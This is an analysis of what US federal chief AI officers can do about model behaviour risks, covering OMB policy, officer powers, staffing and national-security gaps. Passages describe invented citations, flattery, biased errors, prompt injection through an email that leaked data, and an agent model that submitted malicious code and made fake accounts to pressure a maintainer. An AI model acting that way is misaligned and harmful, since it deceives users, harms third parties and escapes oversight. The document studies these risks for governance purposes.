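# What agency chief AI officers can realistically do about model behavior risks

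## The chief AI officer's job and the meaning of model behavior risk

Each US federal agency must name a chief AI officer to promote its use of artificial intelligence (AI) and oversee the risks. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets AI rules for federal agencies, set out the current job description in its memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (April 3, 2025), which officials usually cite as M-25-21. The memo covers executive agencies, including independent regulators, but excludes AI in national security systems.

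OMB lists ten duties for the officer, most of them about adoption and administration. The officer advises the agency head, sits on councils, keeps a yearly inventory of AI uses, helps prepare the workforce, sees that the agency shares its code, and tracks spending. Oversight of how the AI performs falls mainly under one duty, which is to make sure that the agency has processes for "high-impact" AI, roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people.

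The job's emphasis has shifted toward adoption since the post was created. The earlier guidance, quoted in GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, listed "managing risks from the use of AI" among the officer's responsibilities, alongside coordination and innovation. The equivalent sentence in the 2025 memo tasks the officer with promoting "AI innovation, adoption, and governance", and risk management appears further down the list. The oversight role remains, but an officer who works through the memo in order reaches adoption first. Oversight depends on whether the officer can find out how the agency's models behave, notice when that behavior changes, and act on it.

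### What model behavior covers

Model behavior means the text, scores and labels an AI model produces when someone uses it, and any actions it takes through the surrounding software. The term does not imply that the model has intentions. A model behavior risk is the risk that an output or action is harmful, false or unrequested. For example, a chatbot giving a veteran the wrong filing deadline is a model behavior problem, while a stolen database or a server outage is not.

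OMB makes nearly the same distinction under another name, "risks from the use of AI." These are risks to the safety, fairness, lawfulness and so on of a decision or action that AI informs, influences or carries out. The term excludes risks to the privacy, security and confidentiality of the data that goes into a model. OMB counts these risks whether or not a human checks the output. It also includes cases where an application fails to act and gives no notice, which is sensible because omissions are hard to spot. But the term covers only risks to decisions and actions, so a false summary that nobody relies on would not qualify. And some of the risk factors OMB lists are really choices by the agency, such as giving AI a task it is poorly suited to.

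Invented facts, which engineers call hallucinations, are the most familiar kind of bad behavior. A language model writes by predicting plausible continuations, so it can produce a plausible but fake citation as readily as a real one. The best-known federal case is at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which launched Elsa, a generative AI tool for its employees, shortly after it got its first chief AI officer in early 2025, according to GovCIO Media. CNN reported in July 2025 that, according to FDA employees, Elsa had cited studies that do not exist and misrepresented real ones. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, responded that he had not heard those specific concerns and that use of the tool was voluntary. The employees' accounts establish that the failure happened but not how often, so it is hard to judge how much checking the tool's output needs.

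Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is harder to catch because users tend to like it. A model whose training rewards answers that people rate highly can come to agree with whoever is asking. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, and conceded that the update had made the model overly flattering and agreeable. The product's name had not changed, so a customer who had tested it a month earlier would have had no obvious reason to test it again. In a federal office the harm would probably be less dramatic. For example, an investigator might type in a theory of a case and get back a tidy memo supporting it, which nobody is likely to complain about.

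Uneven treatment of groups becomes visible only when someone counts errors group by group, because each error looks like an ordinary mistake. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, published a large study of face recognition algorithms in December 2019. Its researchers, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka, found more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white ones when the software compared one photograph with another. The gap was often a factor of 10 to 100, and it varied a great deal from one algorithm to the next, so an officer could not have predicted a product's behavior just from knowing that it did face recognition.

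Another model behavior risk is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a document. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, with no fully reliable way to tell them apart, so a sentence planted in an email or a PDF can work as a command. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, pass internal data to an outsider even if the recipient clicked nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

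That case involves both model behavior and security. The damage is a data leak, which is the security staff's responsibility, but the cause is the model's response to a piece of text. OMB's list of risk factors includes the deliberate manipulation of AI but not data confidentiality. Both offices therefore have reason to take on the problem, and each could easily assume that the other is handling it.

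The last kind concerns agents, AI systems that take actions, such as running code or sending messages, as well as answering questions. An agent can do things that nobody asked for. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute described a July test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. When a model only produces text, a person can usually read it before it does any damage, but an agent can act before anyone checks. OMB's list of risk factors has no separate entry for unrequested actions. The closest is a general entry about outputs that contribute to harmful or unsafe outcomes.

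### Model, system and use case

Each of these risks depends on more than the model alone. OMB defines an AI model as a component of an information system that turns inputs into outputs using computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques. The AI system is the software around the model. OMB takes its definition of this term from Congress' *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act*, which excludes any "common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", such as a word processor. A use case is the job an agency gives the software. OMB's definitions section omits "use case", which is odd because agencies list use cases in their inventories and OMB's safeguards apply to them.

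Suppose an agency buys access to one commercial language model. In the correspondence office, employees paste in their notes and ask for a first draft of a letter, which someone rewrites before it goes out. In the benefits office, a contractor has built a screening tool on the same model. The tool gives the model each application, its attachments, and a page of standing instructions, and the model returns "likely eligible" or "likely ineligible" with a short reason. A caseworker with forty files to clear usually accepts the model's answer. Both offices use the same model weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs.

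Suppose the model invents a figure once in every two hundred documents. The letter writer knows the facts and will probably catch it. In the benefits office, the caseworker has no particular reason to doubt an invented income figure, and a family could lose its support as a result. Uneven treatment is barely an issue with the letters but may be unlawful in the screening tool. Employees write the notes that go into the letters, but applicants supply the documents that go into the screening tool, and any of those documents could contain planted instructions. If the contractor later lets the tool send denial letters by itself, the tool will be acting as an agent.

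Testing the bare model is therefore not enough for either office, because the standing instructions, the documents and any filters also affect the output. The use case determines how serious a given error is. OMB follows the same logic when it presumes that AI that decides eligibility for benefits is high-impact but does not presume this of AI that drafts letters.

The distinction can also cause problems for an agency. If the letter writers use the model through a button in their word processor, their tool may no longer count as an "AI system" under the statute, even though the model is the same. If they begin to use the drafting aid to sort incoming applications, they have created a new use case without changing the software. OMB calls a change of that size a "significant modification", a term that covers a new purpose as well as new code when the change makes earlier evaluations misleading.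 When the vendor updates the model, both offices may receive the update on the same day, even if the agency is monitoring only one of them.

### How the post came about

Federal AI rules have grown quickly in number. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed agencies' obligations under five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. Only some of these shaped the chief AI officer's job.

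The first was the White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), which President Trump signed on December 3, 2020. It set nine principles for civilian agencies' use of AI and started the yearly use case inventories. It also gave each agency 30 days to name a "responsible official" to coordinate the principles, a forerunner of today's chief AI officer. The order already outlined much of the later policy. For example, one principle requires agencies to test their AI regularly and keep a way to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" applications that depart from their intended use. The order did not cover the Defense Department or the independent regulators.

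Congress followed within the month with the AI in Government Act, which Trump signed on December 27, 2020. The Act required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. It also set up a center of excellence at the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, according to AI Law Wiki's *AI in Government Act of 2020*. OMB cites the Act as the law that required it to issue M-25-21.

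Two years later, on December 23, 2022, the Advancing American AI Act put the inventories into law. Its inventory provision, Congress' *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* (2022), requires OMB to make agencies keep and share their lists. The requirement lasts five years, so the statutory duty will lapse around the start of 2028 unless Congress renews it.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, was the first to require agencies to appoint a chief AI officer, according to GovCIO Media. OMB gave the details in memo M-24-10, which the Center for American Progress, a think tank, dates to March 2024.

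Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and signed Executive Order 14179 three days later. The new order described earlier AI policies as barriers to innovation (Federal Register, 2025) and gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and a companion memo, M-24-18. OMB took 70 days, replacing M-24-10 with M-25-21 on April 3. The new memo kept the chief AI officer post, though OMB could have dropped it. With Biden's order gone, the requirement to have such an officer rests on that memo.

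The most recent change is Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on September 29, 2026. It directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording until they are amended. M-25-21 still uses "AI" throughout.

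As a result, agencies have begun to use different titles for the same post. By October 19, 2026, GovCIO Media was listing chief SI officers at the Treasury and the Federal Trade Commission, and an acting chief super intelligence officer at the Department of Health and Human Services. Commerce, Labor and State still had chief AI officers.

The renaming order did not change the legal definitions of AI. It defines "Super Intelligence" as what section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code already calls artificial intelligence, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives set by humans. This can be confusing because AI developers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. In a federal document,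 the phrase can refer to a modest statistical model that ranks claims for review. M-25-21 uses a separate definition of AI from a 2019 defense act, and the order did not change that definition either.

Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to submit proposed legislative language defining "super intelligence". That put the deadline at November 28, 2026. No proposal seems to have become public, and on December 6 Giella was still giving the borrowed definition as the one in the order. The adviser may still have met the deadline, since a draft can go to the president without being published. The draft would have no legal force until Congress passed it, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has predicted that Congress will keep the old term except for models at or near actual superintelligence. For now, anyone looking for an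 agency's AI in its policies, inventories and contracts needs to search under both names.

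## What federal policy lets the officer decide

A chief AI officer who finds a model misbehaving has only the powers that federal policy assigns to the post. In M-25-21, OMB gives the officer the final word on a few decisions and asks the officer to set up procedures that other people carry out. The officer only advises on spending. OMB says officers "must have the necessary authority" for their duties but leaves each agency to decide what that means. All other officials, including those who sign contracts, set budgets and approve information systems, keep the authority they have under other laws and policies. The table below sorts the main powers by how much say the officer has.

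| Matter | The officer's part | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Waiving a safeguard for a high-impact use | Decides, and may not delegate the decision | Other officials coordinate, and OMB receives a report |
| A finding that a use is not high-impact | May overrule it at any time | Another official makes the finding |
| Exempting a pilot from the safeguards | Certifies that the pilot may go ahead | The program office runs the pilot |
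| Measuring how high-impact AI performs | Sets up the process | Other staff usually do the measuring |
| Independent review of high-impact AI | Sets up the process | A reviewer outside the development team comments |
| Stopping non-compliant high-impact AI | Oversees compliance, with no stated power to order a stop | The agency must stop using it |
| AI governance board (large agencies) | Serves as vice-chair | The deputy secretary chairs |
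| Spending on AI | Advises and helps track it | The agency head and budget officials decide |
| Accepting the risks that remain | No stated part | An official "at the lowest appropriate level" signs |
| Contracts | No stated power | Contracting officials sign |
| Authorization to operate an information system | No stated power | The system's authorizing official signs |

The safeguards in the table are the seven "minimum practices" for high-impact AI: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, operator training, human oversight, a route of appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. Only the officer can excuse a use case from any of them. OMB allows a waiver only if the officer finds in writing, from a risk assessment of that particular system, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably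 impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary. The officer can revoke a waiver at any time, which gives the officer leverage over programs that depend on one.

OMB presumes that 15 categories of AI use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis and decisions about benefits. An official who concludes that a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must notify the officer in writing. The officer can overrule that conclusion, but the official does not need the officer's consent, so the conclusion stands if nobody reads the notice. Uses outside the 15 categories require no notice, so the officer has to find borderline cases there some other way.

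Advice from other agencies can also lead programs to classify their AI as not high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An officer who disagreed about a particular hiring tool could still apply the minimum practices to it.

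Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the officer certifies them. People who deal with the AI should still be able to opt out where possible, and the program should apply the practices where it can. OMB sets no numeric limits on scale or duration, so an officer can write them into the certificate, such as one field office for 90 days. A careful officer probably should, because running a pilot with no end date amounts to deploying the AI without the safeguards.

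Independent review gives the officer less leverage. The reviewer must work at the agency and must not have helped develop the AI. The reviewer's comments go into the impact assessment and to the person accepting the risk, who can accept it despite them. OMB wants that person to be as junior as is appropriate, and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the outcome of the work that the AI supports. This is reasonable because the head of a benefits program, for example, knows what a wrong denial does to a family and will have to answer for it. But that person also has a backlog to clear and may have requested the tool.

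### When a program office refuses to stop

OMB memo M-25-21 requires an agency to "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality" if a high-impact use case does not comply with the minimum practices. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document their compliance. The duty covers only the AI functionality, so an agency could switch off an AI screening feature and keep the case management software around it. OMB makes "agencies and their CAIOs" responsible for a set of requirements that includes this one, which gives the officer good grounds to raise a breach. But the duty to stop falls on the agency, and the memo does not give the officer the power to order a shutdown.

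Suppose the benefits office described earlier never tested its screening tool before using it, and the program manager refuses to suspend it because applications are piling up. The manager might argue that the tool is not high-impact because a caseworker makes the final decision. OMB leaves some room for this argument, because AI can be part of a high-impact process without its output being a principal basis for the decision. But OMB also says that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. If the case files show that caseworkers nearly always accept the model's answer, the officer has good reason to overrule the manager.

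The manager could then ask for a waiver or present the tool as a pilot, but both need the officer's agreement. If the officer refuses both, the program's only lawful options are to comply or stop.

If the manager carries on, the officer has to rely on someone else's authority. The deputy secretary chairs the governance board and can usually give the manager an order. The officer can also take the case to the agency head, whom the officer serves as senior adviser on AI. OMB can ask for evidence of compliance in its periodic reviews, so reporting the breach accurately may bring some outside pressure. The official who authorized the information system could withdraw that approval, but the decision is the official's. Some officers have more direct control because they hold a second post. At Commerce and Labor, for example, GovCIO Media lists the same person as chief AI officer and chief information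 officer.

All of these people may prefer to keep the tool running, and it is better to find that out before an incident than during one. OMB requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that is not performing at an appropriate level. M-25-21 does not prevent an agency head from naming the chief AI officer in that plan as the person who can suspend a tool. This is probably the most useful thing an officer can ask for, since it would give the officer the authority to carry out a plan the agency must already have.

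The problem is harder when a program follows every rule and its tool still behaves badly. Suppose the benefits office has tested its tool, found that it invents a figure in one of every 200 applications, recorded this in the impact assessment, and kept caseworkers and appeals in place. The program manager then accepts the risk. The officer may think the error rate is far too high, but M-25-21 has no procedure for overruling a risk acceptance. OMB requires agencies to stop using AI when "proper risk mitigation is not possible", and the officer could argue that this is such a case. However, OMB sets no error rate at which mitigation stops being proper, so the manager can argue the opposite. The officer has firm authority over whether the program followed the required steps, but the program mostly decides how well the model has to behave.

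The officer has even fewer tools when a use is not high-impact. An assistant that flatters investigators or misstates a regulation in an internal summary may never come under the minimum practices, and the duty to discontinue does not apply to it. The best remaining tool is the agency's generative AI policy, which OMB says should set the terms of acceptable use and establish safeguards and oversight. If the officer can get a suspension clause into that policy, the clause would cover everyday chatbots as well as high-impact systems.

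### What the officer lost in 2025

The officer had more authority under the previous memo, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024). It listed 21 duties for the officer, seven of them under the heading of managing risks, and gave officers "primary responsibility" for carrying out the memo on behalf of the agency head. M-25-21 contains no equivalent phrase and has the officer work "in coordination with" other officials.

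The most important loss is in enforcement. In M-24-10, OMB told officers to set up controls with procurement, legal and other staff to keep the agency from using non-compliant AI. This included helping authorizing officials weigh AI risks when they evaluated authorizations to operate. An information system needs that authorization before it can run, so the officer had a say at a step programs could not easily avoid. M-25-21 drops this duty, and OMB now describes accepting AI risk as separate from the authorization process.

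Officers also no longer have a listed duty to conduct risk assessments themselves. The processes they set up to measure performance, which used to cover the agency's AI applications in general, now cover only high-impact ones. Under M-24-10, the officer personally decided whether a use in a presumed category fell outside the rules. Now another official decides, and the officer may object. OMB no longer sets a minimum number of meetings for the governance board, which previously had to meet at least twice a year with the deputy secretary present.

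The difference is easy to exaggerate. In 2024, OMB had officers "assisting" with authorizations, which is well short of a veto, and M-24-10 was in force for only about a year. M-25-21 also kept the officer's power over waivers. Still, the 2024 wording gave officers something to cite when they wanted to block a non-compliant tool. In 2026, they have to rely more on their agency's own policies.

The administration presented these changes as a way to cut delay. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the 2025 policies promised that accountability for AI would follow the existing process for government IT, without new layers of approval. A program that no longer waits for a central office can move faster, but similar tools may get very different treatment. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, has warned of fragmented governance and uneven protection across agencies.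 Leaving risk acceptance to individual programs could produce the same unevenness within a single agency.

### One person to promote AI and police it

In the same fact sheet, the White House describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". But they also decide on waivers and can overrule a program that has labeled its own AI as low-risk. One objection to this arrangement is that an officer whose superiors measure success by the number of AI tools in use has a reason to grant waivers and accept low-risk labels.

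According to the White House, officers promote adoption "for lower risk AI" and mitigate risks for higher-impact AI. Someone first has to decide which uses are high-impact, and a bias toward adoption would do the most harm in that decision. A single purchase can also fall into both categories, such as a model that drafts letters in one office and screens benefit applications in another.

The double role also predates the current administration. In M-24-10, OMB gave officers one list of duties that included both conducting risk assessments and advocating for the benefits of AI, inside the agency and to the public.

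An officer who helps programs adopt AI learns of their projects early. M-25-21 does not generally require a program to tell the officer before it buys or builds an AI tool. The use case inventory is required only once a year, and written notice to the officer is required only for some determinations. An officer with a reputation for blocking projects may therefore first hear of a tool from the inventory, when the contract is already in place and staff depend on the tool. An officer who helped choose the tool could have asked for test access or suggested a narrower task before the agency signed, when both are much easier to arrange.

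This seems right, although it rests on a guess about how program offices behave. Early knowledge also does not make an officer willing to stop a project they have spent a year recommending, and it may well make stopping harder.

The objection is strongest for waivers and for overruling determinations, which the officer decides, and weaker for risk acceptance, which someone else signs. An agency can reduce the conflict without changing federal policy by choosing its independent reviewers carefully. OMB requires only that a reviewer work at the agency and have had no part in developing the AI, so the officer's deputy could qualify. A reviewer from the civil rights or program evaluation office, with no stake in adoption figures, would be a better choice. Publishing waivers with their reasons also helps, because outsiders can then see how often the officer has excused a program from the rules.

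### Which duties rest on statute

Most of these powers come from an OMB memo, which OMB can replace, as it did in April 2025. The memo is the source of the requirement to have a chief AI officer, the minimum practices, the officer's powers over waivers, determinations and pilots, and the specific duty to discontinue non-compliant AI. The deactivation principle in Trump's 2020 executive order gives that duty some support, but a president can revoke an executive order without Congress.

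Statutes support a smaller set of duties, mostly paperwork. The AI in Government Act requires OMB to issue guidance and, according to OMB, is the basis for the compliance plans that agencies must publish every two years until 2036. The Advancing American AI Act requires the inventories of AI uses until that provision lapses. The OPEN Government Data Act is the basis for the duty to list agency data, which can include the data used to develop and test AI. If OMB withdrew M-25-21 tomorrow, agencies would still have to list their AI uses, but no statute would require them to have an officer who could question the list. By contrast, Congress wrote the CISO's role into FISMA.

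People outside government have little power to enforce the memo either. OMB states that M-25-21 governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public. A family that lost its benefits because of an untested model would need another law to sue the agency. Enforcement therefore depends on the agency's leaders and OMB, and both have instructions to speed up adoption.

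Congress has considered establishing the officer's role in law. Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2023, which would have required each agency to have a chief AI officer. A Senate committee approved it 10 to 2 that July, MeriTalk reported. A bipartisan House version followed in June 2024, according to FedScoop. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

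The idea came back in 2026, when Representative Ted Lieu included a section on chief AI officers in a much larger House AI bill dated April 21. The subtitle containing that section reuses the old bill's full name, "AI Leadership to Enable Accountable Deployment". A separate House proposal, dated June 16, would write the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer into an existing defense law as the leader of the department's work on developing and deploying AI, but it would not cover civilian agencies. Neither text seems to have become law. In October 2026, GovCIO Media was still tracing agencies' appointments to Biden's executive order and Trump's memo.

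A statute would protect the post from being changed by a new memo, but it would not necessarily give the officer more power. Congress could copy the 2025 duties into law without letting the officer order a shutdown. An officer judging such a bill should first check whether it lets the officer suspend a system and requires programs to give notice before deploying one.

### National security systems

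None of the powers described so far apply to AI that is part of a national security system. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarizes the legal definition as covering federal information systems that involve intelligence activities, code-making and code-breaking for national security, command of military forces, or equipment integral to a weapon. The exclusion depends on the system rather than the department. At the Pentagon, a chatbot that answers employees' questions about leave would ordinarily come under M-25-21, while a model inside a targeting system would not.

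Some gaps depend on the agency instead. OMB exempts the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices and the inventory, even when their AI is not part of a national security system. The Defense Department has to follow the minimum practices for ordinary systems but does not have to list its individual use cases. M-24-10 partly made up for such omissions by requiring agencies to publish total figures for uses they did not list individually, but M-25-21 has no such requirement.

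Until June 2026, a companion policy covered the excluded systems. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) stated that every federal use of AI would fall under either M-24-10 and its successors or the framework itself. The framework provided for cataloguing and monitoring high-impact uses, so the rules for national security AI roughly paralleled the civilian ones.

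President Trump ended that arrangement on June 5, 2026, with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". That guidance appears to include the framework. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), identifies the rescinded memorandum as President Biden's from October 2024.

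In its place, Trump ordered OMB's director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, to issue a new policy within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. The White House wants that policy to be as consistent as possible with civilian rules such as M-25-21, but only "to the extent appropriate". It is unclear whether they have issued it. If they have not, national security AI has lost its old government-wide rules without getting new ones. Individual departments would still have their own policies, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which Trump told the defense secretary to update by the same deadline.

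NSPM-11 does not mention chief AI officers. The White House assigns responsibility for lawful use to commanders, directors and agency heads, so a chief AI officer at a national security agency has whatever role those leaders choose to give. The memo also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that companies cannot, without the government's knowledge and approval, materially modify AI systems that national security staff depend on. This goes further than the civilian rules in M-25-21, which require monitoring that can detect changes to high-impact AI after deployment but do not require the government to approve them. A similar approval rule would help civilian officers who are worried about unannounced model updates.

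The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the rest of the memo only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The memo does contain some concrete assignments. For example, it gives defense and intelligence officials 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. But they need to publish the methods only "where appropriate", so civilian officers who want to use them may never see them.

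## Who holds the job and with what staff

A chief AI officer can refuse a waiver or overrule a low-risk label only if the agency has filled the post and the officer has time for the work. OMB's M-25-21 requires the officer to be at senior executive level at the 24 large agencies that the Chief Financial Officers Act covers. Elsewhere the officer must be at least a GS-14, the second-highest grade on the main federal pay scale.

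An officer's rank matters most in a dispute. The head of a large benefits program is often a senior executive, so an officer of the same rank can object as an equal. A GS-14 officer at a small agency will often be objecting to someone more senior, but small agencies have fewer layers of management, so the officer may deal directly with the agency head.

OMB also lets an agency add the role to an existing job, usually that of the chief information officer, who runs the agency's IT, or the chief data officer. Holding both jobs can give the officer more direct control over AI systems, but it leaves less time for the AI role. A chief information officer dealing with a network outage will probably postpone impact assessments.

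### The officers in October 2026

GovCIO Media's list of AI leaders, updated on October 19, 2026, covers 23 agencies, not counting the White House and two bodies within larger departments. Some entries come from agency websites and others from LinkedIn profiles, so the counts below could be off by one or two.

| Status of the post | Agencies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Officer not listed as acting | Agriculture, Commerce, Defense, Education, Environmental Protection Agency, Federal Trade Commission, General Services Administration, Labor, Treasury | 9 |
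| Acting officer | Health and Human Services, NASA, National Science Foundation, State, Transportation, Veterans Affairs | 6 |
| Officer named in the agency's compliance plan, but with a different job title on LinkedIn | Interior, Office of Personnel Management | 2 |
| No known holder | Energy, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, Justice, Social Security Administration | 5 |
| No such officer listed | National Archives | 1 |

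Nine of the 17 named officers hold a second post with its own title. The acting officer at Health and Human Services and the officers at Commerce and Labor also run IT. The Federal Trade Commission's chief AI officer is also its acting chief information officer and chief data officer. Defense and Transportation each have a single post that combines AI with data or digital services, which brings the number of officers with combined roles to 11.

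Treasury is the clearest case of an agency whose permanent AI officer has no other listed job. The General Services Administration may be another, but its officer joined as chief data scientist and may still hold that job. Federal technology officials commonly hold more than one role. GovCIO Media & Research's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats* found overlapping roles at at least 11 of the 15 cabinet-level agencies, counting information, data, technology and security chiefs as well as AI officers.

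Seven chief AI officers are serving in an acting capacity, if the one at the Office of Personnel Management is still in place. The State Department's officer has been acting since January 2025. An acting officer can presumably sign the same papers as a permanent one, but is less able to take on a long dispute with a program office that expects a new officer soon.

A post with "no known holder" may still be filled. Homeland Security's previous chief AI officer was also its chief information officer (CIO) and left both jobs in August 2026. GovCIO Media could not determine whether the acting CIO had also taken over the AI role, and it had the same difficulty with Housing and Urban Development.

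If a post really is empty, nobody can grant a new waiver, because the officer may not delegate that decision. The safeguards are therefore stricter on paper, but there is also no one to overrule a program that has labeled its own AI as low-risk. Losing that check probably has the larger effect, because a program with a low-risk label doesn't need a waiver.

Turnover causes a similar problem more slowly. The National Science Foundation's previous acting officer served nine months, too short to see a full yearly cycle of inventories and waiver certifications. Homeland Security's previous officer stayed about 17 months. The Food and Drug Administration's first officer, who was in charge when the agency launched Elsa, left in June 2026. Among the current officers, only those at Agriculture and the General Services Administration appear to have held the post since 2023. A new officer can read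 the files but will not know how a tool behaved a year ago unless someone kept the test results.

### How the first officers compared

*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) is the best earlier baseline, with data up to October 20, 2024, near the end of the Biden administration. Researchers at Stanford and the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, searched public sources for a chief AI officer at each of 266 agencies. They also drew on anonymous interviews with officers.

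A systematic search found named officers at 80 agencies, or 30 percent, including all 24 of the large agencies and nine of the 11 other independent agencies with more than 1,000 employees. Two years later, GovCIO Media could not name an officer at five of those 24 large agencies. A reporter's list is less thorough than a systematic search, but the officers have become harder to identify from outside.

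Most chief AI officers also had another job in 2024. Wang and colleagues classified 89 percent of the named officers as "dual-hatted", meaning they already had another main job when they received the AI role. The share in the 2026 list is lower, between half and two-thirds, but this may not be a real decline. That list includes few small agencies, which can least afford a separate officer, and its entries are short and may leave out a second title.

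The officers' backgrounds are more relevant to model behavior. Of the 80 officers, 45 had identifiable technology experience outside government, and only a minority of those seemed to have worked in AI-focused fields. All but one were internal appointments. The 2026 group looks similar, and many of its members built their careers in IT management or data. One exception is the Pentagon's officer, who used to lead Project Maven, a program that uses AI to find objects in military imagery.

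A background in IT or data helps with much of the job, such as maintaining the inventory and dealing with vendors. It helps less with deciding whether 200 test questions are enough to show that a chatbot rarely invents a regulation. An officer who lacks that skill can hire someone who has it, so the size of the office matters more than the officer's own background.

Former officers' later careers also suggest who takes the job. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (October 2026) examined 27 former chief AI officers and found that the post mostly reinforced their existing careers and seldom redirected them. This fits with agencies usually adding the role to an existing job, since a data chief who keeps that job during the appointment is likely to look for data jobs afterward.

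Twenty-seven people is a small group, though it may be a large share of everyone who has left the post. Each person accounts for almost four percentage points. For a figure near 50%, a standard margin of error for predicting what future officers will do would be roughly 19 points either way. The group contains only people who left, many of them probably during the upheaval of 2025, so it is weak evidence about officers who stayed. The general pattern is believable, but finer comparisons, such as between officers from IT and those from data science, would rest on a handful of people.

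Travis Hoppe's career shows the kind of variety a general pattern can hide. Hoppe, the first chief AI officer at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, began as a researcher on protein folding and moved into data science during 15 years in government. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *A Former CDC AI Chief's Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government*, he is now chief AI officer at a company called GroundVue. Because he holds the same title in a different sector, the move could count as either continuity or change.

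### Money and staff

Public figures on the size of these offices are scarce, and the best ones on money are budget requests from 2024. According to Wang and colleagues, about a third of agencies asked Congress for AI funding specifically in their fiscal 2025 requests. Those agencies sought an average of $270,000 to run the chief AI officer's office. The average excludes the Defense Department, which proposed $435 million for its chief digital and AI officer, but that office also builds and buys technology.

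With benefits and overhead, $270,000 pays for perhaps one or two specialists. Requests can also differ from actual spending. Some agencies may have received less than they asked for, and others may have lent IT or data office staff to their officer without a separate budget line.

The same shortage appears in the 2024 compliance plans in which OMB required agencies to explain how they would follow its AI memo. Of the 42 agencies that filed one, 28 named barriers to using AI responsibly, most commonly limited resources, a lack of skilled staff and inadequate technical infrastructure. Setting up a committee was easier, and 37 agencies mentioned an AI governance body.

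The plans gave less detail on day-to-day safeguards. Twenty-five agencies were writing guidance for generative AI, but only 14 specified safeguards and oversight, and only nine explained how these would work. An agency may do more than it writes in a plan, but a team with a working method for testing chatbots would have had good reason to describe it.

The staff shortage may well have worsened since then. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* examines the cuts that the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency helped drive. About a quarter of the AI-specific federal job listings in its analysis dated from 2024 or later, so many of the people who filled those jobs were still on probation, and easier to dismiss, when the cuts began in February 2025. The government also closed 18F, a small digital services team that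 had worked with other agencies for years. It is unclear how many AI specialists left, and agencies may have hired others since.

Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs have cited hiring and developing an AI workforce and finding enough technical resources and money as challenges, according to GAO. The department has reported 90 high-impact AI uses, which gives a sense of how much work a chief AI officer can face.

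Reviewing ninety high-impact uses would take roughly two full-time people. This rough estimate assumes that the officer's office spends 40 hours a year on each use, enough to read the impact assessment and the test results, look through some case files, and question the program office about anything odd. The reviews would total 3,600 hours a year, and a full-time employee works about 1,800 hours after leave and holidays.

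The 40 hours per use is an assumption, and the staffing estimate depends heavily on it. At 10 hours per use, one half-time employee could do the reviews but would have little time for anything beyond the paperwork. At 100 hours per use, the office would need five people. None of these figures includes time for running new tests or for any testing of the general chatbots employees use for everyday work.

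Two people is a small staff for a department the size of Veterans Affairs, and an agency with only a few high-impact uses could manage with part of one person's time. The difficulty is finding people who can do the work and keeping them free to do it. An officer who holds a second post and relies on a borrowed analyst could easily fall short of even the low estimate.

### The Pentagon's empty positions

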